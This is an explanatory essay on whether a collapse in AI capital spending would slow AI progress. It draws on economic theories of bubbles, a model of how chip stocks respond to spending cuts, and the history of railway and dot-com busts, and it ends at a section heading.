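# Investment busts and technology trends: railways, fiber, dot-coms and AI

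## What a spending bust can and cannot stop

An investment bust is a large, fast fall in capital expenditure (capex) on a technology after a boom, usually with bankruptcies. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, chips and buildings. British railway companies went through a bust in the late 1840s, American railroads failed in waves from 1873 to the 1930s, and telecommunications and internet companies crashed after 2000. Much of what they built stayed in service after their investors had lost their money.

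Since 2025, economists and journalists have been asking whether artificial intelligence will be the next investment bust. *Technology Bubbles* (2025), by the economist Paul Krugman, describes the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, when enthusiasts were right about the technology but wrong about its profits, and capital spending plunged and a recession followed. Krugman meant readers to see the resemblance to AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts annual AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

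Halving that spending would be a disaster for many shareholders and lenders, but the effect on AI is less obvious. It might stop or slow the growth of AI capability, or mainly change who owns the hardware and the companies. People who disagree about this often have different trends in mind.

### Spending, capacity, use, price, performance and ownership

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while installed capacity is the stock of working equipment that exists on a given date, such as miles of track or the total computing power of the world's AI chips. A city that halves its budget for new buses still has its old ones, and its fleet grows if it continues to buy a few.

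Use is how much service people draw from that capacity. Unit price is what a user pays for a unit of service, such as an hour on a chip. Frontier performance is the best result the technology can deliver at a given date, regardless of cost. Ownership is also separate, since a machine's owner and user can be different companies.

These quantities already differ widely in AI, without any bust. Epoch AI counts chips in "H100 equivalents", based on the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five best-equipped AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of those running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, most of them rented. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute (the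 amount of calculation available to train, test or run models), but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor xAI.

Price depends on demand as well as capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but the hourly rent for a chip rose by roughly 30% in 2026 because demand grew even faster.

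Frontier performance is the hardest of these to tie to total spending. Training a leading model requires one developer to have a great deal of compute, so the leaders' share matters as well as the world total. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI data center, by computing capacity, had doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. Leading developers could therefore keep growing for a while by taking a larger share, even if total capacity grew slowly. But their share can only grow so far. In one case Epoch AI works through, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Frontier performance could also stall while chips stood idle, if nobody would pay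 for the next big training run.

### Why bankrupt assets keep running

In a hypothetical example, a company borrows $100 million to build a data center. It expects $30 million a year in revenue and $10 million a year in operating costs (power, staff and repairs), but revenue is only $15 million. The $5 million left after operating costs is not enough to service the debt, and the company fails. The data center is still worth running, because closing it would save $10 million a year but lose $15 million in revenue. The $100 million is a sunk cost, meaning it is gone whether or not the machines run. A buyer who pays $15 million for the data center recovers the money in three years.

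Alfred Marshall set out this rule in *Principles of Economics* in 1890. Over short periods, producers take their stock of equipment as fixed, and it can pay them to produce at any price above what he called prime cost, the extra expense of making the goods. His example was a bale of cloth with a prime cost of £100 and another £100 needed to cover its share of general expenses and profit. The maker gains in principle from any price above £100, but Marshall thought the price would rarely fall below £150 in practice, because each producer fears spoiling the market for later sales. So a glut need not push prices all the way down to operating cost.

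Marshall also saw that the rule has a time limit. In another example, he imagined a tax on printing presses. At first the tax takes some of the owners' earnings without changing the output or price of printing. Then, as old presses wear out, printers buy fewer new ones, so supply shrinks and the price rises. A bust works in much the same order, hurting owners at once and users only when equipment wears out and nobody finds it worth replacing.

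Uncertainty makes owners hold on for longer than Marshall's rule would suggest. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modeled a firm whose output price follows a random walk, moving up or down unpredictably from its current level. Leaving the business and coming back both cost money, so a firm that is losing money on every unit may still do better to wait for a recovery. In his solution, firms exit only when the price falls to a level below operating cost, and enter only when it rises to a level above operating cost plus interest on the cost of entering. Investors therefore also hold back from new building at prices that would, on a simple reckoning, repay it. After a crash, old capacity lingers and new spending is slow to return. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that real firms do stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses.

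Railroad bankruptcies show courts applying the rule fairly literally. When the Wabash system in the American Midwest failed in 1884, a federal court handed it to receivers, managers who run a bankrupt business on the court's behalf. The Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *Central Trust Co. v. Wabash, St. L. & P. Ry. Co.* (1886), reviewed their record. In the first ten months of 1886 the road earned $5,296 a mile against expenses of $3,997. The receivers had also spent $1.3 million on bridges and $445,000 on steel rails, so the bankrupt railroad was in better repair than the solvent one had been. The judge ordered them to stop running only those lines east of the Mississippi whose earnings had not exceeded operating expenses, and even there he allowed 30 days for someone to guarantee the losses. (The receivers had run nearly all of these branches at a loss for two and a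 half years. They became pointless when another court took away the main line that they connected to.)

The Wabash was one of many railroads to fail. Lubben (2004) reports in *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* that by June 1894 the depression of 1893 had brought down 126 American railroads, which held a quarter of the industry's capital. Yet the country's track grew from about 35,000 miles at the end of the Civil War to almost 195,000 in 1900, through two waves of failures. In 1940 bankruptcy trustees were operating more than 60,000 miles of line. In Britain, too, hardly any of the lines from the 1840s mania went unused, because revenue covered running expenses, according to Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and historian of manias, who spoke to Transformer for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* Growth and continued use did not make the railroads good businesses. Lubben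 found that large American railroads that had been through receivership before the First World War were more than two and a half times as likely to fail after the war as those that had not.

Liquidating a bankrupt firm (selling the business off) can leave its assets less well used. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson, 2019) compared liquidated firms with otherwise similar ones that reorganized and carried on. The comparison was possible because American courts assign bankruptcy judges at random, and some judges push more firms into liquidation than others. An earlier version of the paper used data on 129,000 bankrupt establishments and tracked who occupied the premises afterwards, how many people they employed and what they paid. New users got less out of the liquidated firms' property in the long run, mainly where there were few potential users or where finance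 was hard to get.

This matters for AI because its hardware is specialized. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that a data center full of AI chips is good at mathematics but poor at storage or backup, and is often far from its users. If demand for AI calculation collapsed, these data centers would have few other customers. Those limits would matter much less if only the financing collapsed, because buyers could still use the hardware for AI. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five biggest developers at the end of 2025, so there were plenty of potential buyers then, though fewer would have cash if a bust hit them all at once.

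### How quickly capacity responds to a cut

The link between spending and capacity is simple bookkeeping:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t + A_t - R_t$$

Next year's capacity $K_{t+1}$ equals this year's capacity $K_t$, plus additions $A_t$, minus retirements $R_t$. Additions equal spending multiplied by price-performance, the amount of capacity a dollar buys. If every machine lasts $L$ years, this year's retirements equal the additions made $L$ years ago. National statisticians measure capital in essentially this way. The approach is called the perpetual inventory method, and OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) describes it as the most widely used.

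This example uses round numbers that roughly resemble those for AI chips. Each chip lasts five years. Sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year and reached 60 units last year. Sales in the four years before that were 24, 9.6, 3.8 and 1.5 units, so the stock is about 100 units. Spending then halves and stays flat. If price-performance does not improve, additions are 30 units a year. If it improves 1.4-fold a year, additions are 42 units in the first year, 59 in the second, and so on. The table also has columns for a complete stop in spending and for an asset, such as cable or track, that lasts for decades.

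| Years after the cut | Chips, spending halved, no gain in price-performance | Chips, spending halved, 1.4-fold yearly gain | Chips, no spending at all | Cable or track, spending halved, no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 127 | 139 | 97 | 130 |
| 2 | 154 | 194 | 94 | 160 |
| 3 | 174 | 267 | 84 | 190 |
| 4 | 180 | 358 | 60 | 220 |
| 5 | 150 | 460 | 0 | 250 |

If spending is cut in half and there is no technical progress, the stock of chips still grows for four years. In the fifth year it falls from 180 units to 150, because the 60 bought in the last year of the boom are retired and only 30 replace them. The stock of cable bought on the same schedule keeps growing, because cable lasts for decades. If spending stops altogether, five-sixths of the chips still work after three years, but none do after five.

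The cut immediately ends fast growth. If the boom had continued, the stock would have reached 247 after one year and about 9,700 after five. A stock of 460 is a collapse compared with that path, but it is also more than four times the starting level. Both descriptions are correct, and many arguments about busts arise because each side uses a different one.

Epoch AI's estimates offer a check on the example's inputs. It estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more each year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. These figures are consistent with the growth in spending. The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, have been raising capex by about 70% a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5. Spending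 growth has therefore supplied somewhat more than half of the growth in compute sales (on a logarithmic scale), and better chips the rest. If spending is flat, only the growth from better chips remains. In the example, the stock settles down to growing by 40% a year, the rate at which the chips improve.

The result is only moderately sensitive to that rate. If spending halves and chips last five years, price-performance has to rise by only about 15% a year to keep the stock from ever shrinking. If it rises by 40% a year, spending could fall by about four-fifths before the stock shrank. But progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. Five years at 6% would not keep the stock from shrinking if spending halved. A bust might also change the rate itself, lowering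 it if chipmakers cut research or raising it if they cut their profit margins to keep customers.

Asset life matters just as much. The OECD manual warns that such estimates depend crucially on how long assets last, and people dispute the figure for AI chips. If the chips last three years instead of five, the stock in the no-progress case peaks in the second year and falls below its starting level by the third. Chips wear out, but owners will also retire a working chip early if newer ones do the same job with so much less power that the old chip's rent no longer covers its electricity.

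Retirements can usually be ignored during a boom. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database leaves them out, which is reasonable because growth is fast enough that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock (84 of 99 units in the example). Without that growth, in a bust, leaving them out is no longer safe, and a few years later retirements are as large as shipments were during the boom.

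Something close to the example happened in the United States in 2001. Mark Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004) that business spending on computers fell by 23.4% that year. Computer prices fell by 20.6%, so the quantity of computing that businesses bought fell by only 3.5%. In 2002 the quantity rose by 22.9%. Businesses spent no more on information technology as a whole in 2002 than in 1999, but they bought 30% more of it.

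Spending on communications equipment fell by about as much in 2001, 21.1%, but measured prices fell by only 3.9%, so the quantity dropped by 17.9%, and then by a further 7.6% in 2002. Doms suspected that the official index missed much of the real fall in communications prices, so the true contrast was probably smaller. Still, similar cuts in spending had very different effects on what businesses received, because price-performance improved at different rates.

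### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The equation does not determine how deep a cut would be or how long it would last, whether chips would keep improving during it, how much capability a given amount of compute yields, or who would end up with the machines.

Economic theory can explain why investors overshoot and why use often spreads after they have lost their money, but it gives few estimates of how large these effects are. Historical cases provide some estimates, but only for a handful of busts, in assets that mostly lasted far longer than a chip. Engineering records are the useful sources on frontier performance, because they date each advance in fiber or chips and so show whether laboratories slowed down when their customers stopped buying. Cost statistics covering many technologies are relevant to whether prices fall because factories produce more. If they do, a bust would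 slow the improvement assumed in the example.

Estimating how much less capable AI would be if compute grew by 40% a year instead of 150% requires models of AI progress, not just the evidence above. The estimates depend heavily on how much progress the modeler attributes to better methods and how much to more hardware. Market data from 2025 and 2026 can show who has borrowed, what chips rent for and how long they stay in use. Little can be measured in advance about who would own AI after a bust, so the best available evidence is the judgment of people who know the industry, some of whom have money in it.

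## Economic theories of technology booms and busts

Economists have several explanations for why investors overspend on new technologies. Some think large networks get built only because investors overspend. Others think much of the overspending is waste, and a few have built models in which share prices soar and collapse even though nobody has made a mistake. These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens to the technology after a bust.

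### Perez's surges

Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development at University College London, set out the best-known historical theory in her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) lists five technological revolutions since 1771: mechanized industry and canals, steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, cars and oil, and information technology. Each takes 50 to 60 years to spread through the economy, with a crash near the middle.

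Perez calls the years before the crash "installation". Old industries are running out of profitable investments, so financiers move their money into the new technology. Many of the new companies fail, but a few make enormous profits, and soon there is more capital than there are projects. In the "frenzy" that follows, investors stop looking for dividends and buy shares to resell them. During Britain's railway frenzy, railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7% of national income and nearly 55% of gross fixed investment. After the crash comes a turning point, when governments rewrite the rules of finance and control of investment passes from financiers to the companies that make things. If that goes well, a "deployment" period follows, in which growth is steadier and the technology spreads to the rest of the economy.

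Perez thinks the frenzy does necessary work. Established firms and institutions resist change, and it takes fierce competition and pressure from the stock market to force new methods on them. Networks also have a special problem. A railway line is worth more when it connects to other lines, so early builders can expect poor returns until much of the network exists. Perez told Transformer that bubbles raise enough investment to complete a network before any of it can be used profitably. (She does not count AI data centers as infrastructure of this kind.)

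She also argues that investors in the frenzy mistake technical certainty for commercial certainty. By then, engineers have had decades of practice and know what they can build. Canal makers, for example, could reliably promise to join almost any two rivers. But at the same time, growing competition makes profits harder to predict.

Perez expects a technology to spread most widely after the crash, but only if governments make suitable choices. In her account, the golden age that followed the crash of 1929 began only after the Second World War. Her theory covers the use of a technology much more than its frontier performance. It also describes crashes in technologies whose engineering was already fairly settled, and AI's engineering may not be.

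The main objection to Perez's theory is that she fits the phases to events after they have happened. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, points out that in her 2002 book she treated the dot-com crash as the turning point. By 2009 she had extended it to a "double bubble" that ended with the financial crisis of 2007–08, and in 2019 she wrote that the world was still at the turning point and had not yet had its golden age. Thompson had thought the golden age was the two decades after the dot-com crash, when billions of people came online. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) recalls that in 2017 someone asked Perez why the digital revolution had already run longer than any earlier one. Part of her answer was that people live longer now, so the older generation takes longer to hand over power. That may be true, but if a turning point can last two decades, the theory can't be used to predict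 how soon a recovery will follow a crash.

*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes work by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch on 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which led to speculative bubbles. The bubbles required uncertainty about a technology's commercial value, small investors who could buy in, and a story that aligned their beliefs. A bubble may help to build some networks, but many technologies have developed without one.

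### The argument that manias are useful

Perez's point about networks resembles a more general argument that innovators would create too little without a mania, because they keep so little of the value they create. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, illustrates this with the "alchemist's fallacy". Someone who learns to turn lead into gold will soon have imitators, who will make gold cheap. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went mostly to consumers.

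Suppose a network costs $100 million and is worth $400 million to society, but its owner can collect only $80 million. A careful investor will not build it, so society misses a net gain of $300 million. In a mania, somebody builds it and loses $20 million, but society still gains the $300 million. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, has defended speculation on roughly these grounds. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in their book *Boom*, add that shared excitement coordinates people, because each is more willing to take a risk when others are making complementary bets. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argues more simply that "industrial bubbles" are less harmful than financial ones and may even do good.

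The example assumes that the network is useful, but a mania may not produce a useful one. If the $100 million pays for a second line beside an existing one, society may gain almost nothing. Harford asks why anyone would expect investments driven by fear of missing out to be close to what society needs. He quotes the *Edinburgh Review* on the railway bubble of the 1830s, when two, three or four rival lines often started at once between the same places. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told him that relying on a bubble to fund railways left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, while much of Europe used central planning. Without a mania, a country may therefore still get railways through central planning.

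Harford also counts fraud and political influence among the harms. George Hudson, the "railway king", sat in Parliament while paying shareholders dividends out of newly raised capital. How far the losses spread depends on who lent the money, and Quinn is somewhat reassured that the damage is limited when banks stay out of a bubble.

On this argument, users keep the benefit of whatever the boom built. But if only a mania can overcome the shortage of incentives to invest, the shortage returns when the mania ends, and the technology then gets only the improvements that cautious investors will pay for.

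### Crashes without mistakes

It is also possible that investors in a boom are not making a mistake. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, modeled an economy with an old technology in general use and a new one whose effect on productivity, $\psi$, nobody knows. It might even be negative. Switching at once would be too risky, so a representative investor tries the new technology on a small scale and learns from the results. In the simpler version of the model she then makes one decision, on a fixed date, about whether to convert the whole economy. She converts if her estimate of the gain is high enough:

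$$\hat{\psi} \;\ge\; -\frac{\log(1-\kappa)}{A} + \frac{1}{2}(\gamma-1)\,A\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cost of converting as a share of capital, $\gamma$ (above 1) measures her dislike of risk, $\hat{\sigma}$ is her remaining uncertainty about the gain, and $A$ is a positive number that increases with the time left to use the technology. She requires a larger expected gain before converting if she is more uncertain or if converting costs more.

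While the trials are small, their failure would hardly affect the investor's wealth. As adoption becomes likely, her whole wealth starts to depend on the new technology, so she demands a higher return for holding its shares, which lowers their price. Good news therefore pushes prices up by raising expected profits, but also pushes them down by making adoption, and the risk that comes with it, more likely. The profit effect is stronger early on and the risk effect is stronger later, so prices rise and then fall, even though investors expect a fair return at every date. The pattern looks like a bubble partly because people study the technologies that turned out to succeed.

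In Pástor and Veronesi's model, the crash happens because the technology is about to be adopted across the economy, and productivity improves afterwards. They thought the internet fitted this pattern. The Nasdaq index reached its low in 2002, and American productivity growth accelerated sharply after that.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that, with the standard settings, share prices crash only when the decision date is fixed. Just before that date, a little good news can move adoption from "never" to "now", and risk jumps. If the investor can choose when to adopt, risk and share prices both rise smoothly. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the version with flexible timing behaved much the same as the one with a fixed date, but they showed only its ratio of market value to book value,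 which falls even while prices rise.

The dot-com data do not support the theory either. Under the theory, share prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of Nasdaq companies fell steeply along with their prices. In the AI boom, prices and profitability had risen together up to early 2026. I think this rebuttal is convincing about the crash in prices, but it doesn't disprove the sensible idea that small trials come before large-scale adoption.

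*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) presents a model in which innovation creates a bubble even though investors are rational and know that it will eventually collapse. The bubble collapses when the underlying productivity process changes and strong spillovers from the technology stop. In this model, a crash would be a symptom of slower progress, whereas Pástor and Veronesi treat it as a symptom of success. It is impossible to tell from share prices alone which of these is happening.

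Even telling whether there is a bubble is hard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, found that widely used statistical tests give too many false alarms when technology is driving growth. After correcting for this, they found explosive dot-com prices mainly between December 1999 and March 2000, and none in the AI rally of 2020–2025. But a boom can itself raise the technology measures used in the correction, so the method may miss real bubbles. This makes their negative result for AI weaker evidence than their positive result for the dot-coms.

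### What boom money pays for

High share prices affect the technology itself when they change what people invent. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied this with more than a million American patents. They counted an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and had risen by more than 50% over five years. This gave 74 bubble years across 49 industries between 1962 and 2017. (They accept that the rule catches some booms that were justified.)

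Companies and inventors obtained about 15% more patents in a technology class during a bubble. The stock market also valued a company's patents 40% to 50% more highly, but the company's later profits, sales and productivity did not improve to match. A new patent hurt competitors' profits as much as it did in normal times, yet competitors' share prices did not fall.

Haddad and colleagues explain this by disagreement about which company will win. Some investors buy Facebook and others buy Twitter, each group expecting its own company to win, so neither worries about the other company's inventions. Both companies can then raise money as if they were going to win. Some of their inventions only take customers from the other company, so the model implies that a bubble can produce too much innovation. This is the opposite of the argument from Nordhaus's 3.7%. Both effects can be real, since an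 invention can benefit consumers greatly while also taking a competitor's business. But because some of the gain to inventors comes from their competitors, a fall in patents after a crash overstates what society has lost.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared those funded in busy ("hot") quarters with those funded in quiet ("cold") ones.

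| | Hot quarters | Cold quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups receiving first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public.

Companies funded in hot markets succeeded less often than those funded in cold ones, but their successes were more valuable and more inventive. Carelessness among investors doesn't fully explain this pattern, because it should have made the successes worse as well as rarer. High share prices in boom years account for some of the gap in value, but a smaller gap remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year. The same investors also backed riskier companies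 in hot markets than in cold ones, although the larger successes came mainly from the most experienced investors.

Plentiful money seems to make investors more willing to experiment. Because hot markets might simply occur when there are better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this using money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so venture funds receive more when buyout funds do, whatever the quality of new ideas. The part of the venture boom that they could predict from buyout fundraising five to eight quarters earlier had the same effects, but somewhat stronger. The patent results cover only the one company in nine that went public, so they provide little evidence about what the failures invented.

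### What a bust takes away

A shortage of money should discourage experiments through what Janeway and colleagues call financing risk. A start-up usually needs several rounds of funding before it can support itself, and the investors in one round rely on others to pay for the next. If they expect money to be scarce, they may turn down a healthy company even though they have cash themselves, and companies with radical ideas are affected most.

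Venture capital does seem to behave this way. *Financial Distancing* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) found that early-stage deals fell by 38% in the first two months after COVID-19 reached the United States, while late-stage investing changed little. Over four decades, the patents of venture-backed companies in recessions were less cited, less original and less general. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues) attributes this to investors moving their money to less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit. VoxEU's *Venture capital-backed innovation and recessions* adds that start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession, and so could carry on for a while, showed no relative decline in quality.

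Evidence from the Great Depression is more hopeful. In *Crisis Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti compared places with more and less financial distress, and found that distress caused a sudden and lasting fall in patents by independent inventors, then the largest source of patents. But the average quality of the remaining patents rose enough that total later citations did not change, according to the paper's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted in 2020. Perhaps the inventors dropped their weakest ideas, rather than their boldest as venture capitalists did in later recessions.

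A technology's maturity may determine whether a bust slows its development or merely changes the owners. Janeway and colleagues review studies of 46 products, from cars to penicillin, in which a rush of new companies gave way to a shakeout, long before there was a venture capital industry. One explanation is that companies try many designs until customers settle on one, and then the makers of the others leave the market. A shakeout at that stage does the technology little harm. A bust that arrives while important designs are still untested could prevent some of them from being tried. A bust could also slow improvement in a settled design if costs fall mainly through producing more, as the experience curve suggests.

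The size of either loss depends on how much of the research relies on outside investors rather than profits or government funding, how long those other sources last, and whether the canceled experiments would have worked.

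## British railways after the manias

Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. Private investors paid for almost all of the construction, while governments elsewhere were heavily involved in funding railways, so Britain is a good place to study what happens when investors lose confidence. Much of what is known about the first and last manias comes from Andrew Odlyzko, who also noticed in the 1990s that forecasts of internet traffic were wrong.

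### The 1830s: a crash that came good

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the mileage it authorized each year is a record of investors' enthusiasm. That mileage rose from 201 in 1835 to 956 in 1836, although investors had little evidence to go on. The 30-mile Liverpool and Manchester Railway had done well since 1830, but nobody knew whether a line almost four times as long, such as the London and Birmingham, would be profitable. Share prices fell in the financial panic of 1837, and in 1838 Parliament authorized only 49 miles.

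Spending on construction still rose after the crash, from £6 million in 1837 to £11 million in 1839, or 2% of national income, because investors paid for their shares in instalments. The buyer of a £50 share might pay £2 at first, and then had to answer "calls" for another £3 or £5 every few months as construction went on, up to the full £50. Much of the money promised during the boom was therefore spent after the crash.

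*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) follows an investor who held one original share in the London and South Western Railway and bought every new share offered. In June 1835 the investor had paid £10 for a share worth £5.50. By the end of 1843 they had paid £95.50 in total, and their shares were worth £172. A year later they were earning 9.68% a year in dividends, while government bonds yielded about 3%.

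Most lines did less well. In January 1840 a group of major railways, excluding the three best, had a market value of £14.9 million, although shareholders had put in £18 million. Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares, to avoid further calls for capital. But dividends on 52 established railways reached 4.3% of the money paid in by early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847. The network had grown from 208 miles in 1833 to 2,044 in 1843. Investors concluded that a slump in railway shares was nothing to worry about, and they later lost money as a result.

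### The 1840s: promises and results

The second mania was much larger. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or about 7% of national income, according to Odlyzko (2010) in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. An index of railway share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849.

Investors could have foreseen the trouble. Until 1845, promoters gave Parliament revenue estimates from "traffic takers", professionals who forecast how much business a line would get. Their estimates implied profits of only about 7% of capital, compared with the 10% to 15% that promoters had promised in the 1830s, but investors thought the estimates were too cautious. Parliament stopped asking for them in 1846.

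Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures that the lines, taken together, would disappoint. Parliament's approvals up to 1848 would have brought the network to almost 12,000 miles. To earn the £3,000 a mile that many investors seem to have hoped for, it would have needed revenue of £36 million a year, six times what all British railways earned in 1845. Even the usual promise of £2,000 a mile would have required £24 million, which the industry did not earn until 1859. Dionysius Lardner, a writer on science, published a survey in October 1846 showing that profits would be meager, but construction continued.

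*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) compares what promoters promised with what the new lines delivered. The last two rows of this table follow from the others.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Share of revenue spent on running the line | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly earnings after running costs | £1,200 | £500–750 |
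| Return on construction cost | 6% | 1.25–2.5% |

The East Anglian Railway, in the flat farmland of eastern England, was one of the worst cases. Its promoters expected to spend £8,786 a mile on construction and take in £1,070 a mile each year. The line cost £18,342 a mile to build, and in 1855 it still took in only £687 a mile.

These returns were very low, but the typical new line still earned about twice what it cost to run, which is why Odlyzko found that hardly any lines went unused. The same arithmetic explains why companies finished lines that they already knew would earn poor returns. Suppose a company has spent £15,000 a mile on a line and needs another £15,000 a mile to complete it. If the finished line earns £750 a mile each year after running costs, that is a 2.5% return on the whole cost, too low to justify starting the project when government bonds pay 3%. But it is a 5% return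 on the money still to be spent, so the company is right to finish the line.

### Which lines got built

The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, tracked what happened to each year's authorizations. Its inspector, Captain Douglas Galton, gives the miles opened by the end of 1858 in his report for that year, in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*.

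| Year authorized | Miles authorized | Share open by the end of 1858 |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 98% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 88% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 49% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 23% |
| 1848 | 371 | 17% |

Railway companies that got their permission near the end of the boom often gave up on their lines, while those with a year or two's head start had usually spent too much to stop. All of these projects had at least ten years to reach completion, so the later ones did not simply run out of time.

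The next table sets authorizations beside spending, mileage and revenue, using figures from Galton and Odlyzko.

| Year | Miles authorized | Investment (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 |
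| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
| 1851 | 135 | 9.9 | 6,890 | 14.4 |
| 1852 | 244 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 |
| 1853 | 940 | 10.2 | 7,639 | 17.2 |

Share prices peaked in 1845, authorizations in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. New projects practically ceased in 1849 and 1850, yet the network grew by about 1,300 miles in those two years. Spending fell by more than three-quarters between 1847 and 1851, while revenue rose every year.

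When new projects came back, they were more modest. The average British railway had cost £34,243 a mile by 1858, but lines that Parliament authorized after 1848 cost only £10,500. Many were rural branches. Of the 426 miles that opened in 1858, 372 had a single track.

### Traffic, fares and speed

The crash affected railway construction much more than railway use. The first two columns here come from UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018), which reproduces figures from the *Cambridge Economic History of Modern Britain*.

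| Year | Passengers (million) | Freight (million tons) | Earnings on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | 24.7 | 5 to 6 | 4.9% |
| 1850 | 72.9 | 38 | 3.3% |
| 1860 | 153.5 | 88 | |
| 1870 | 322.2 | 167 | 4.8% (1872) |
| 1880 | 596.6 | 232 | |
| 1900 | 1,114.6 | 420 | |

Passenger numbers doubled in the 1850s, while the length of the network grew by about half. Passenger growth was still slower than during the boom. The Peel Web, a history website, gives 30 million passengers for 1845 and 111 million for 1855. Combined with the table, these figures imply growth of about 19% a year from 1845 to 1850 and 9% a year from 1850 to 1855. Some slowdown was probably inevitable once the main cities had their lines.

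Fares are harder to track. Passenger revenue divided by passenger numbers fell from about 31 old pence (there were 240 to the pound) per journey in 1845 to 21 in 1850 and 19 in 1860. Tickets in each class may have become cheaper, but the share of passengers traveling third class also rose, from half in 1845–46 to 65% in 1870, according to *Railways operation and economic impact* by the history blogger richardjohnbr (2008). Average revenue per ton of freight hardly changed in the 1850s, at about 39 pence, though freight may have been traveling farther.

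Running costs did not improve dramatically either. Staff per mile of open line fell from 12.3 in 1848 to 9.5 in 1851, then rose to 11.7 in 1858 as traffic increased. Revenue per employee was about £210 in both 1850 and 1858, so the railways mostly grew by hiring more people to carry more traffic.

For passengers, the closest measure of frontier performance was speed. In *Time is Money*, Leunig (2006) studied timetables in England and Wales from 1843 to 1912 and estimated what the same journeys would have cost without trains. By 1912 the saving was worth 14% of national income, with time accounting for 10 of those 14 percentage points. Time savings became more important mainly because more passengers were poor people who would otherwise have walked, although trains also got faster. In 1865 third-class travel cost about a penny a mile and already made up half of all passenger miles. A rise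 in speed over seventy years can't show whether the crash delayed faster trains by a few years, but it does suggest that wider use mattered more to the public than the speed of the fastest train.

### Who lost, who gained and who ended up in charge

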